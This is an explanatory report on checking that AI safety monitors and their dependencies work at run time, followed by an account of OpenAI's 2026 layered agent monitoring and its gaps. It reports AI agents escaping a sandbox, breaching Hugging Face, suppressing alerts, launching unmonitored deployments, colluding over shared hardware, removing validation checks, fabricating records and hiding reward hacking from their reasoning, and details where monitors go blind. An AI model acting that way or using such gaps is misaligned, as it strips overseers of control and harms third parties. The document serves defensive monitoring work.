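# Checking at run time that AI safety monitors and their dependencies are working

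## What a safety monitor depends on and how it can fail unnoticed

Companies that build or deploy AI systems usually do not rely on training alone to prevent harm. They also run safety monitors, which watch a system's inputs, reasoning, outputs or actions and raise an alarm or intervene. A monitor can be as simple as a list of forbidden patterns, or it can be a second language model that scores the risk of what the first one did. Engineers call a monitor a guardrail when it sits in the request path, where it can block or change what passes. Other monitors work from records and can only report, sometimes hours later.

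A monitor also depends on other things, such as an input feed, a model, a log store, a network, a configuration file and a channel for alerts. Any of these dependencies can break while the monitor's own code stays correct. *Monitor-Validity Failures* (Liao, 2026), a study of publicly repaired bugs in guardrail and agent software, gives a small example. NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit for putting guardrails around language models, ran a rule that searched a model's output for a forbidden pattern. The search found a match, but the toolkit never passed it to the code that decides whether to block. The output went through, even though nothing had crashed and the guardrail was still switched on.

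A silent failure is a fault that stops a monitor from providing protection but produces no sign of it. Run-time checks look for such faults in the live system, before a harmful action gets past the monitor and reveals them.

### A monitored coding agent

For example, a company might let a coding agent, which is a language model, edit files and run commands on its servers. Each time the agent acts, its host software writes a record to a log feed. A classifier reads the feed, gives each action a risk score and writes the score to a results database. Every minute, an alerting rule checks the database for high scores. When it finds one, a pager messages the on-call engineer, who can stop the agent. The classifier is a monitor but not a guardrail, because the command has already run by the time the score exists. The company could turn it into a guardrail by making the agent wait for the score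 before acting.

The monitor depends on more than those four parts. The classifier needs its model file, its alarm threshold and a database password, and the pager needs a current rota. AWS's customer guidance page *OPS04-BP04 Implement dependency telemetry* lists measuring an application but neglecting its external dependencies as a common mistake.

An evaluation measures how the agent behaves, and the monitor is part of that effort. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 papers, describes monitoring as an extension of testing into live operation, in which the monitor captures a model's inputs and predictions and looks for deviations from what the model should do. By contrast, a check on the monitor establishes whether the monitor and its dependencies are working now, which a good test score for the classifier can't show. A classifier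 may have caught 95 of 100 harmful actions in tests last spring, but that result applies only when it receives the right input, and it will catch none if the log feed is empty this morning.

### Why silence is ambiguous

Suppose that about once a month, the coding agent does something the engineer should be paged about. The engineer should then expect a week without pages if everything works, but would also see one if the classifier had crashed on Monday. A quiet week is therefore hardly evidence either way, and the problem gets worse as the harm gets rarer. For the gravest harms, which the company hopes never to see, the engineer can't tell from past alarms whether the alarm works.

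*Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo et al., 2017) describes a similar problem in large computing systems, attributing the major breakdowns of cloud services to subtle faults that harm applications but that failure detectors miss. Such faults are arguably harder to notice in safety monitors, because a missing alert doesn't prompt complaints the way a slow cloud service does.

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) gives the most detailed record of such faults in an AI agent system. It documents 22 incidents over eight weeks in which some part of Wu's personal assistant, which is built on language models, failed while every automated indicator showed normal operation. The failures went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days. The system had 4,286 unit tests and 827 governance checks, yet about 70% of the silent failures were found because a person noticed something odd in the assistant's output.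 The record covers one system with one attentive operator, and an AI model helped write both the incident reports and the paper, so the failure mechanisms are more useful than the percentages, which may not apply elsewhere.

In the 60-day incident, backups to an external disk failed because the operating system denied scheduled jobs access to it. The diagnostic tools ran under the same restriction, so they returned nothing, and the system recorded that as normal. Wu's remedy was to record denials separately from empty results. Similarly, the coding agent's classifier should write a row for every action it scores, including harmless ones. Missing rows then look different from low scores, and a simple counter can compare the number of rows with the number of actions.

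### Five questions for a run-time check

Since silence proves so little, a run-time check has to produce positive evidence on five questions:

1. Is the monitor attached to this activity?
2. Is it alive?
3. Is it receiving complete and fresh input?
4. Can it still detect what it should?
5. Does its alarm reach someone able to act in time?

Each of the five questions needs its own check, because sound checks on the other four would miss at least one fault.

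Attachment fails when a team starts a second group of agents with a new launch script that does not write to the log feed. The new agents are unmonitored, even though the classifier is running, receives everything in the feed, and scores a test case correctly, and a test page reaches the engineer. A monitor's coverage is the share of activity it is attached to. Nobody can calculate coverage from the monitor's own data, because the missing agents don't appear in it, so the company needs a count of agents from another source, such as the servers that run the model.

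If the classifier hangs at 02:10, ten minutes after passing a nightly test, the agents keep writing records, the records still reach the classifier's queue in full and on time, and the pager still works. Until the next nightly test, only a check on the process itself would reveal the failure. In Wu's system, a script that monitored other jobs stopped on a malformed character and stayed down for seven days because nothing was monitoring it.

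A monitor's input can be wrong even when its classifier runs correctly. Suppose an update to the logging software moves the text of each command into a new field, but the classifier keeps reading the old one, which is now empty. Every action then gets a low score. The nightly test still passes if the engineers wrote the test record in the old format and insert it directly at the classifier. Liao describes the same pattern in real software, where a guardrail inspects one field of a request while a supported route carries the user's text in another. Counting records won't reveal this problem, so a useful check measures how many records have an empty command field. It also measures the age of the newest record, since a feed that runs six hours late can be complete but still useless.

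A monitor can get worse at detection while everything around it keeps working. Suppose someone replaces the classifier's model with a cheaper one that does not recognise commands for copying passwords to an outside server. The process still runs normally, records and scores arrive in the database, and test pages get through. Only a case with a known right answer would expose the fault. Wu found an extreme example in which 67 governance checks all reported a pass, though they had been running an empty piece of code for months because the program looked for their code under the wrong name.

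Finally, the classifier gives a deletion a very high score and the row reaches the database, but the pager alerts an engineer who left the team in August. In Wu's system, all three alarms failed during a nine-hour outage of the message gateway: a quiet-hours filter suppressed the messages of one, another only wrote a warning to a log, and a restart script reported success without verifying it. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey on robots and other AI systems that act physically, notes that human intervention protects little when operators lack the information, time or authority to act. A page to someone without permission to stop the agent therefore fails this check too. In a guardrail, the alert goes to the code that blocks rather than to a person, so the NeMo bug is also a failure of this kind.

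Not all of these faults start as engineering accidents. Coding agents at OpenAI have suppressed safety alerts and removed a monitor, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*.

An attached monitor can fail by being dead, blind or unheard. A dead monitor has stopped running. A blind monitor is running, but the evidence does not reach it or it no longer recognises what it receives. An unheard monitor detects the harm, but no response follows. A dead monitor produces no new output, so checking the time since its last output can expose it. An unheard monitor's correct results remain in a database, where investigators can find them later. A blind monitor is the most misleading of the three because it keeps producing reassuring results.

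Liao confirmed 18 failures across 11 software projects. In five of them, the monitor detected the problem, but the step that should have acted on its result was broken. In most of the others, the evidence was in a field, stream or channel that the monitor didn't read. Liao chose cases that could be reproduced reliably and excluded obvious crashes, so these counts don't show how common each kind of failure is in practice.

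### What an "OK" from a health endpoint establishes

Software usually checks that a service is working by calling its health endpoint at intervals. This is a web address that returns the status code 200, meaning "OK", if all is well. *Why Health Checks are Like Sidewalks* (Nolan, 2022) points out that these checks can vary widely. The simplest endpoint returns 200 whenever anything calls it, which shows only that the process is running, while a more elaborate one tests dependencies or performs a computation from end to end. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software in containers, has separate probes for whether a container has started, whether it is running and not stuck, and whether it can receive traffic. None of these probes would reveal that the coding agent's classifier has started to score everything as harmless.

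So a plain "OK" from the classifier shows that it is running but leaves the other four questions open. AWS's *Choosing the right health check with Elastic Load Balancing* similarly warns that the provider's basic status checks do not cover the software inside a machine or its ability to reach external dependencies.

A sign that a system is running may come from the wrong component. *Muslim* (2026), a paper on an Arabic voice assistant in public use, describes a system in which the machine running the agent can go silent while the website still returns HTTP 200, the code for success. The agent therefore sends a regular signal to a checker outside both the website and the agent. The system's health page also has a middle status, "degraded", for cases such as an agent that is running but not registered with the component that carries the audio. A simple check would report an agent with this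 attachment fault as healthy.

### The methods in outline

The regular signal in that design is a heartbeat, a message sent at fixed intervals whose absence counts as a fault. The coding agent's classifier might send one every ten seconds, with an alarm after thirty seconds without any. A shorter timeout catches failures sooner but causes more false alarms, because a slow process looks like a dead one from outside. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026), a proposed standard for agents to report their state, relies on heartbeats but treats being alive as only the first dimension of that state. A process can be alive without doing its job, as happened with Wu's assistant after an agent accidentally wrote into a reserved file and switched on a heartbeat mode. For 13 hours the model answered every user message with a bare acknowledgement, which the gateway removed as designed, so the user received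 nothing.

A watchdog is a separate component that acts when an expected signal or answer is missing or wrong. In the running example, it could restart the classifier or suspend the agent. Some watchdogs also set a small problem and check the answer, which catches a process that is still running but producing wrong results. After the gateway outage, Wu adopted the rule that an alert path must not depend on the thing whose failure it reports. A watchdog can also fail, so Wu had it keep updating a file and had an independent job check the file's age. The problem of each monitor needing another monitor is harder to solve when the monitor is an AI agent. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) observes that such monitors inherit the reliability limits of the agents they supervise, and identifies keeping the monitors' failures independent of the agents' failures as a key challenge.

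A synthetic probe is a test case that engineers send through the live monitor to check that it is caught. For the coding agent, it could be a fake record of a password file being uploaded, labelled so that the engineer on call recognises a drill. The probe's coverage depends on where it enters and where the engineers look for the result. Liao uses a related device, the "canary contract", to compare software before and after a repair. It places a harmless marker only in the part of the software that changed, then records whether the monitor detected the marker and, where the monitor should act, whether the action followed. A test that checked only for a match would have passed despite the NeMo bug. A probe that runs from the agent's log record to the pager tests most of the chain, but only for one route at one moment, and it can't reveal agents that a new script launched without a log feed.

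Engineers use a proof test, a periodic and more thorough examination, to find faults that all the frequent checks miss. The company might let a real agent attempt a harmful task in a sealed-off environment, or cut the log feed on purpose and time the response. Wu does something similar with each new guard, deliberately introducing the violation it should catch and confirming that it fires. One such test exposed the 67 empty checks. Proof tests are repeated because a guard that worked at installation can break later, and a fault that appears just after one test can stay hidden until the next. Other industries calculate the interval between tests from failure rates.

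Redundancy means giving the same job to more than one component, such as a second classifier that takes over from the first. As Huang and colleagues point out about cloud systems, spare resources are useful only if someone can detect that the original has failed. The components may also fail together from a shared cause, which engineers call a common-cause failure. For example, if two classifiers read the same log feed, both stop receiving the command text when it moves to a new field.

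The remaining choice is whether an activity continues when its monitor fails. A fail-open system lets it continue unchecked, while a fail-closed system stops it. Faults are easy to miss in fail-open systems. In Wu's system, an automated tool introduced the same programming error into eight scripts. A fail-open guard caught the error and skipped a new validation step in all eight, yet every test passed. A fail-closed guard would have stopped the work, and somebody would have noticed quickly.

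Stopping the work can be needless, though, because the check itself may be broken. Nolan describes how a faulty health check can take down a service that was able to run. Envoy, a program that routes network traffic, guards against this by ignoring the results and sending traffic to all machines when too few pass their health checks. This is sensible for a website, but in a guardrail the same rule would let actions through unchecked when most of the monitors were failing their health checks.

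The coding agent's classifier cannot fail closed by itself, because it reads records of commands that have already run and does not block them. The company would have to build a separate mechanism that suspends the agent when a heartbeat is missed or a probe fails.

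## Monitoring of AI agents inside OpenAI in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a sealed-off environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI already had a monitor for agents. In March, Tarre (2026) reported in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* that a language model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, read the reasoning and tool use of internal coding agents after each session and sent suspicious cases to people for review. OpenAI said it used this monitor across its standard internal deployments. But the July incident began in an internal cybersecurity evaluation where OpenAI had not switched on its misalignment monitors, according to *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language article in Diario TI. Misalignment here means behaviour that departs from what the developer expects, such as deceiving people, acting without authorisation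 or manipulating a test.

The agents ran on a research model that OpenAI uses only internally. They bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet, coordinated through an improvised message board, ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained credentials there. Later they gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. More than 30 hours passed between the escape and the breach of Hugging Face, so a person would have had time to step in if anything had raised an alarm.

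This was a failure of coverage. No monitor was reading what these agents did, so a better classifier or faster alerts would not have helped. Cybersecurity evaluations are admittedly hard to monitor, because the agents are supposed to attack the test target and the monitor has to distinguish those attacks from attacks on anything else.

On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* listed expanded chain-of-thought monitoring among the company's stronger safeguards. This monitoring reads the reasoning a model writes out as it works. OpenAI described the enlarged system on 29 October in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026).

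### Four automated layers and a human responder

The system first screens activity using little computing power, then uses more on whatever still looks suspicious. OpenAI numbers the automated layers from 0 to 3.

Layer 0 consists of activation probes. A language model computes large arrays of numbers, called activations, as it processes text, and a probe is a small classifier trained to detect worrying patterns in them. OpenAI has tuned the probes to catch as many cases as possible, which causes many false alarms. Running the probes requires access to the model's internals, and because each probe is trained on a particular model's activations, a new version of the model may well need new probes.

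NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that two kinds of activity skip the probes and go straight to Layer 1: frontier reinforcement learning, in which OpenAI trains its most advanced models by rewarding them for results, and internal use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

In Layer 1, a language model reviews the agent's recent conversation, chain of thought and tool use, with the same context the agent had when it acted. It looks for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate evaluations. For frontier training and internal Codex use, the review happens at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to free space in its context window (the limited text a model can take in at once). A long turn therefore delays the review. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes for these uses.

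The reviewer has more dependencies than the probes. It needs a complete transcript, a capable model, a suitable prompt and informative written reasoning from the agent. That reasoning may become less informative as models gain control over what they write.

Layer 2 is an agent that investigates the cases the reviewer flags. It can read the monitored agent's whole available history across several context windows, look up what an evaluation was for, and write and run code in an isolated environment to examine evidence. Knowing the purpose of an evaluation would have mattered in July, when the question was whether the hacking had gone beyond the test. OpenAI runs two versions: a security investigator, which looks for events that may need intervention, such as a sandbox escape, and an alignment investigator, which looks for behaviour worth studying. Both depend on OpenAI storing the transcripts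 and the reviewer flagging the case.

Sensitive workloads also have Layer 3, an automated investigation that compares the transcript with network logs and other telemetry before deciding whether to alert a person. A transcript contains what the agent wrote and what its tools returned. Network logs come from different equipment, so they can show a connection that the transcript omits. The logs are useful only if the network equipment records the right traffic and the investigation can match the log entries to the agent.

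The last stage is a human responder, who can investigate and stop the activity.

Because these layers run in sequence, a real case reaches a human responder only if every layer passes it on. If three layers each passed on 90% of real cases, and their misses were independent, the responder would see about 73% of them (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). Adding a layer removes false alarms and saves computing power, but it can't recover a case that an earlier layer dropped. Layers that read the same transcript can also fail together when the transcript is incomplete.

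OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November) uses "defense in depth" for a wider arrangement that combines monitoring with alignment training, sandboxes and safeguards that block actions. In this arrangement, an agent has to get past several protections before it does harm, so adding another helps. The four monitoring layers should together count as one of these protections.

### What the 5% sample reveals about the probes

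OpenAI is still assessing whether the probes recognise unfamiliar forms of misalignment. In the meantime, it sends the reviewer a random 5% of the traffic that the probes did not flag. Because the sample is random, OpenAI can use the cases found in it to estimate how many the probes miss.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the probes screen a million stretches of agent activity in a week and flag 20,000 of them. The sample adds 5% of the other 980,000, or 49,000, so the reviewer reads 69,000 stretches instead of a million. Investigators confirm 300 real cases among the flagged stretches and 10 in the sample. The estimate of missed cases is 10 ÷ 0.05 = 200, which puts the probes' catch rate at 300 out of 500, or 60%. Because this estimate is based on only 10 cases, chance alone could put the true number of missed cases anywhere between about 100 and 370, and the catch rate between about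 45% and 75%.

The sample works better as a measurement than as a way to catch incidents. A single missed stretch has only a one-in-twenty chance of being in it. If an incident produces *k* stretches and OpenAI samples each one independently, the reviewer has a 1 − 0.95^*k* chance of seeing at least one, which is 64% for 20 stretches and 95% for 59. The sample would probably include part of an escape that lasts more than a day, but probably not a single quick password theft.

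The estimate counts only cases that the later layers recognise, so it would omit any kind of misbehaviour that neither the probes nor the reviewer can detect. It also does not cover frontier training and Codex, which bypass the probes. An estimate for that traffic would have to measure what the reviewer misses, but Diario TI describes no similar sample of activity that the reviewer has cleared.

The probes' many false alarms make it easier to notice when a probe stops working. If a detector that normally flags thousands of stretches a day stopped, its daily count would drop sharply, and a simple alert on that count would reveal the failure.

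### Coverage and the workloads that agents launch

OpenAI now has stated rules for what it monitors. For models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, it monitors every reinforcement learning run, every evaluation and every environment in which a model runs with tools, according to Diario TI. It also monitors all internal Codex traffic and most workloads of the models it considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking. For models at Astra's level, the rule on evaluations closes the kind of monitoring gap involved in the July incident. "Most workloads" is less precise, and could mean 55% or 95%.

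METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety nonprofits, examined OpenAI's older monitoring system as it stood on 21 July. They estimated that between about 75% and 94% of the traffic from internal agents running on GPT-5.5, or on models at least as capable, was eligible for monitoring, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*. The remaining 6% to 25% or so was not eligible. Eligible traffic can still go unread if the monitor crashes or a record goes missing, so the share that the monitor read can't have been higher than the eligible share and may have been lower.

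Measuring monitoring coverage requires comparing an independent count of running evaluations with the number whose records reach a reviewer, even if a rule requires every evaluation to have a monitor.

That comparison has become more pressing because agents now launch some of the workloads. On 20 October, OpenAI reported that agents doing routine coding work had weakened the monitoring meant to watch them. Zorz (2026), in *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*, adds that the company has seen several cases in which an agent launched a new deployment with monitoring turned off. Monitoring still covered the agent but not the deployment it had started. OpenAI acknowledged that the cases exposed a gap in how it enforces monitoring on workloads that agents launch.

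The gap arises because the monitor reads only the first agent's transcript. That transcript contains the launch command, but the new deployment's later actions go into separate records, which no monitor reads unless somebody connects one. Suppose 20 monitored agents each start five unmonitored workloads. A dashboard that lists only the approved agents would show 100% coverage, although only 20 of the 120 workloads (17%) have a monitor.

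OpenAI has changed one safeguard and plans another. It already required a reviewer called Auto-Review for all internal Codex use, and has now instructed it to detect and block attempts to disable misalignment monitoring. Auto-Review can stop an unmonitored workload before it starts, but only if it detects from a command or code change that monitoring will be absent.

OpenAI intends to require a monitoring safety case for every category of workload and to terminate automatically any workload that falls short. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the monitoring is adequate. A workload would then need positive evidence of monitoring to keep running, so attachment of the monitor would "fail closed", in the terms used for guardrails. The safeguard would not depend on recognising a bad launch, so it would apply whether an agent, a careless engineer or a faulty script had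 left the monitor out.

To enforce such a rule, a company needs a complete list of running workloads. The scheduler that assigns machines to jobs is a natural source, because every workload needs a machine to run on. The company also needs a live signal that a monitor is receiving each workload's records, because a setting can still read "monitoring: on" after the monitor has crashed. Finally, it must choose how long a workload may run before that signal appears. With a one-minute limit, the system would kill healthy jobs whose monitors were slow to start, while a six-hour limit would let an agent run unmonitored for most of a working day.

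The most obvious objection is that a fault in the list could end a training run that has occupied thousands of processors for weeks. Teams that fear this will ask for exemptions, and each exemption is a possible gap in coverage. Where work can resume, pausing it instead of terminating it would reduce the damage from mistakes. Enforcement also reaches only the company's own machines. Some of the code in the July incident ran on Hugging Face's servers, which would not have appeared in any list OpenAI kept. Because the agents in that incident gained administrator access to a research cluster, the list and the program that enforces it should sit behind permissions that no agent on the cluster can obtain.

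### Whether the monitors are running and what reaches them

Far less is public about whether the monitors are running. Neither Diario TI nor OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, of 3 December, gives figures for monitor downtime, the length of the reviewer's queue or the share of reviews that never finish. A company could publish all of these without revealing how to evade the monitors.

Downtime matters here because OpenAI's monitoring is asynchronous, meaning the agent keeps working while the reviewer reads. If the reviewer stalls, the monitoring fails open and the agent continues without review, unless a separate mechanism detects the stall.

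During reinforcement learning, OpenAI tracks the number of misalignment flags across training steps and uses it in deciding whether to continue, modify or pause a run. If the reviewer crashed partway through a run, the flags would fall to zero and the model's behaviour would appear to have improved. Plotting the number of completed reviews beside the number of flags would distinguish a crash from a real improvement.

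There is somewhat more evidence about what the monitors receive. The reviewer gets the context that the agent had, and it runs a check before each summary to cover text that is about to leave the context window. The investigative agent can go back to earlier windows. This makes the monitors less likely to miss a harmful step between two reviews, but they all rely on the transcript, and agents can act in ways that a transcript records poorly. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that agents OpenAI set to attack its own safeguards found a way to communicate through shared hardware. The company then added checks to its monitoring for attempts by models to collaborate. OpenAI found the channel because it was looking for one, and counting missing or malformed transcript records would not have exposed it.

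### Testing whether the monitors would detect an incident

OpenAI evaluates its monitoring by testing it on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, auditing current internal traffic, and red-teaming, in which people or AI agents try to defeat the system.

In the best-known test, OpenAI replayed the recorded behaviour of the July agents with the new monitors running. The system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face in the real incident. According to Diario TI, nobody has published an independent validation of this test.

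The result is encouraging but narrow. OpenAI's staff knew the incident in detail when they expanded the monitoring, so the replay tests the system on a case that helped to shape it. The recorded agents could not react to being watched. The replay also does not test whether the monitors are attached and running, and in July they were not attached. It ends with an alert, so it does not show whether anyone would have read the alert and stopped the agents. The replay may be most useful as a repeated test. OpenAI could run the same record whenever it changes the reviewer's model or prompt, and a missing alert would show that the change had damaged detection.

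Such changes do affect detection. In OpenAI's tests, monitors built on the model GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more cases than those built on its siblings Terra and Luna. The company acknowledges that part of the advantage came from a prompt it had optimised for Sol. Because the prompt was optimised for that model, replacing either one to save money could weaken the monitor without causing any error. Diario TI adds that OpenAI's account gives no numerical detection rates, so the size of the difference is unknown.

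Audits of live traffic can show what the monitors miss in the work agents are doing now, which the replay can't. But serious cases are rare, which limits how much an audit can rule out. If auditors examine 3,000 randomly chosen transcripts that the monitors had cleared and find nothing wrong, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 cleared transcripts contains a missed case. With a million transcripts a week, there could still be as many as 1,000 missed cases in that week.

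OpenAI therefore also tries to produce rare failures on purpose. Its auditor agents alter tasks and environments, watch how a model responds and adapt their next attempt. They have found models using other people's credentials, removing validation checks that blocked their progress and fabricating replacement records. OpenAI says it can use each new example to test whether its safeguards would detect and contain such a failure. In the same article, OpenAI accepts that monitors may miss misbehaviour and that capable models get better at noticing artificial details in a test. A monitor that is itself a capable model might also notice that an incident is staged, so a good test result may not carry over to a real incident.

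Anthropic has published detection figures for a monitor that checks customers' conversations rather than internal agents. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how, after each response, the monitor uses a short instruction to have the Claude model that just answered assess the safety of the conversation. With Claude Fable 5, the monitor flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. The assessment takes little extra computation because the model has already processed the conversation.

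These rates measure agreement with another classifier, so they don't count harm that both miss. The method also makes the monitor depend on the model it monitors, and someone who has manipulated Claude in the conversation may have influenced its assessment too. Anthropic is no more exact about coverage than OpenAI is with "most workloads". BusinessToday's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* reports that self-assessment runs on a large portion of Claude's global traffic. Self-assessment flags conversations for later investigation, and Anthropic leaves blocking to separate real-time safeguards.

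The closer counterpart at OpenAI is a version of its system that monitors outside customers' use of tools with models above its critical cybersecurity threshold. Diario TI reports that this version can pause a conversation but does not routinely send cases to OpenAI's human reviewers. It covers tool-using requests made through OpenAI's Responses API but not those made through its Chat Completions API, so outsiders can identify at least this limit on its coverage. OpenAI also keeps its promises to some customers not to retain their data when it runs this version, which can leave the monitor with less context.

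### From an alert to a response

In September, during an OpenAI training run, a model found that a misconfiguration in DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses, let it reach the live internet from an environment that should have been isolated. OpenAI's monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still under way, according to BusinessToday's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning on its frontier models. According to Engadget, it restarted training on 1 October and now trains these models without internet access.

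This case is better evidence than the replay because every part of the chain had to work together. The monitor was attached and running, it received the relevant record and detected the problem, and its alert reached somebody who could act. But this is only one case, and an escape that the monitors missed would not have produced a response time to report. It also happened in frontier training, which has the fastest arrangements for reaching people.

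Those arrangements depend on the workload and the alert's severity. Top-priority alerts usually reach the security and training teams within 15 minutes. Only alerts from frontier training can page people around the clock, because false alarms are too frequent for OpenAI to do this for all traffic. Alerts from other traffic page people during working hours, but OpenAI has switched paging off for internal Codex traffic, according to Diario TI. Zorz reports that only the highest severity level, P0, pages the security team immediately.

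False alarms are an obstacle because they can far outnumber correct flags when harmful conversations are rare. If one conversation in 1,000 were harmful, a monitor with the error rates in Anthropic's figures would correctly flag 780 of the 1,000 harmful conversations in a million. It would also flag 1% of the 999,000 harmless ones, or 9,990, so only about 7% of its flags would be right. Nobody could page an engineer for every flag, and an engineer who received that many wrong pages would soon stop reading them carefully. OpenAI's later layers exist largely to reduce false alarms, but evidently they don't yet reduce them enough for night-time paging on all traffic.

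The paging hours also affect how to interpret the replay. The July incident began in an evaluation, and Diario TI's description implies that alerts from evaluations page staff only during working hours. If the alert had arrived at seven on a Friday evening, the next working day would have started 62 hours later, at nine on Monday. A lead of a little over 30 hours would have run out during the weekend. Someone might have seen the alert anyway, but a replay that stops at the alert can't show whether anyone would have.

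OpenAI is working on a safeguard that would pause the activity if nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes, much as a watchdog acts on a missing heartbeat. It would help most at night and at weekends. With the planned 30-minute review interval for frontier training and Codex, the longest ordinary delay between a harmful act and the pause would be about 75 minutes: up to 30 until the next review, another 15 that the alert might take, and 30 more before the pause. This estimate assumes that the 15 minutes start at the review, and a slow investigation would lengthen the delay.

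However, the timer starts only when there is a critical alert. If the reviewer has crashed or was never attached, no alert arrives and the activity continues indefinitely. The pause therefore helps only when nobody responds to an alert. To handle a missing monitor, OpenAI would need the termination rule for workloads, or a heartbeat from the reviewer with its own deadline. Frequent false alarms would also pause healthy work, which gives teams a reason to rate fewer alerts as critical. OpenAI would have to watch for that, since it would make the response times look better.

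### Safety cases and outside assessors

On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case like those in aviation and nuclear power, which set out the risks and the evidence that they are under control. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and doubts that it can yet match those industries' rigour, because each new level of AI capability brings complexity that is hard to predict. Its initial guidelines cover technical safeguards, operations and the investigation of misalignment incidents.

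A safety case for a training run has to include claims about monitoring, and these can go out of date during the run. "The reviewer reads every transcript" may be true when somebody approves the safety case but stop being true a week later, after a change to the logging software. The safety case would be stronger if each claim about a monitor named a live measurement and a value at which the run must pause. For example, a run might pause when completed reviews fall below 99% of the transcripts that the training system has produced.

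OpenAI has also begun to let outsiders test its claims. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to work inside the company (The Straits Times, *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*). The researchers had access to internal code, documentation and some of the technical staff, and found several vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. METR first wrote in its notice about the exercise that OpenAI had fixed all of them, but amended the notice on 29 October. OpenAI now says that it has fixed most of them and is still working on one correction, according to Diario TI. METR and Redwood Research have not verified the fixes.

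The terms of the pilot limit what the public can learn from it. OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers, who used company devices that never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which the company could redact sensitive information. The evaluators could not independently disclose what it had redacted, though they said they expected more transparency in future. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a full list of weaknesses would help an attacker and perhaps an agent that could read it, but it leaves readers unable to check the proportions for themselves.

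OpenAI was expanding the monitoring while the outside researchers were there, but they assessed the version from before the expansion. The system OpenAI described in October therefore differs from the one they tested.

Apollo Research, another AI safety organisation, has since announced its own pilot with OpenAI. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026), published on 19 November, sets out six claims that evaluators working inside a developer could test. The coverage claim is that monitors run in all internal deployment contexts. The capability claim is that they would detect a "rogue internal deployment", broadly an AI system running on the developer's infrastructure without the developer's oversight. The trust claim is that the monitors themselves are trusted, which is needed because developers often build monitors from their own internal models, and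 these may share the faults of the agents they monitor.

The proposal focuses on whether anyone would notice an agent subverting a monitor and whether the developer would disclose it properly, and leaves out sandboxes and blocking safeguards. It therefore tests fairly directly for silent failure. To check the coverage claim, an evaluator could ask for the scheduler's list of running workloads, pick some at random and trace each to a completed review. The evaluator could also start a harmless workload without a monitor and time how long the company took to find it. Either test would produce a number, and the company could repeat both weekly after the evaluators left.

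## Monitors that read a model's written reasoning

An outside evaluator who traces a workload to a completed review learns that a monitor read the transcript, but not whether the transcript contained anything useful. OpenAI's reviewer relies on the agent's chain of thought. Suppose the coding agent used to write "the test only tries one input, so I'll return the answer it expects" before cheating on a task, but a newer version writes "simplifying the function" and makes the same edit. A heartbeat can't reveal that the reasoning has become less informative, because the reviewer is still attached and running, and its records arrive complete and on time.

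The agent's monitorability has fallen. Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, define this as a monitor's ability to accurately predict some property of an agent's actions, such as whether they will cause harm. OpenAI introduced their work on 18 December 2025 in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*. Monitorability depends on the monitor as well as the agent. If a model wrote out everything relevant in French, a monitor that couldn't read French would still miss it. The text doesn't have to be a full record of the model's computation. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent doing long multiplication can skip "2 × 2 = 4" and a monitor that knows this will still follow the reasoning.

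Pachocki (2026) explains in *An Alien Mind* that rewarding a model only for its results can keep its reasoning informative, because a model has no direct incentive to leave a bad plan out of its reasoning if training never judges that reasoning. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, calls chain-of-thought monitoring the company's primary bet for checking how its alignment training carries over to new situations.

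*CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 OpenAI paper, gave early evidence for that bet. GPT-4o read a more capable model's reasoning during training and was very effective at catching reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. It did much better than a monitor that saw only actions and outputs. But in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, published the same year, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, called the opportunity to monitor reasoning fragile.

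### When training grades the reasoning

In reinforcement learning, rewards come from a grader, often another language model that scores a transcript of each attempt. If the transcript includes the chain of thought, the model may score worse when it writes that it is going to cheat than when it cheats without saying so. It can then raise its score either by no longer cheating or by leaving the cheating out of its chain of thought, and the second may be easier to learn.

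For this reason, OpenAI had a policy against grading reasoning. In 2026 it disclosed that it had accidentally graded reasoning in some training runs for GPT-5.4 Thinking, GPT-5.3 mini, GPT-5.4 mini and the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 was not affected. OpenAI found the cases only after it built an automated system to detect such grading and scanned past runs with it. By then it had released all the affected models.

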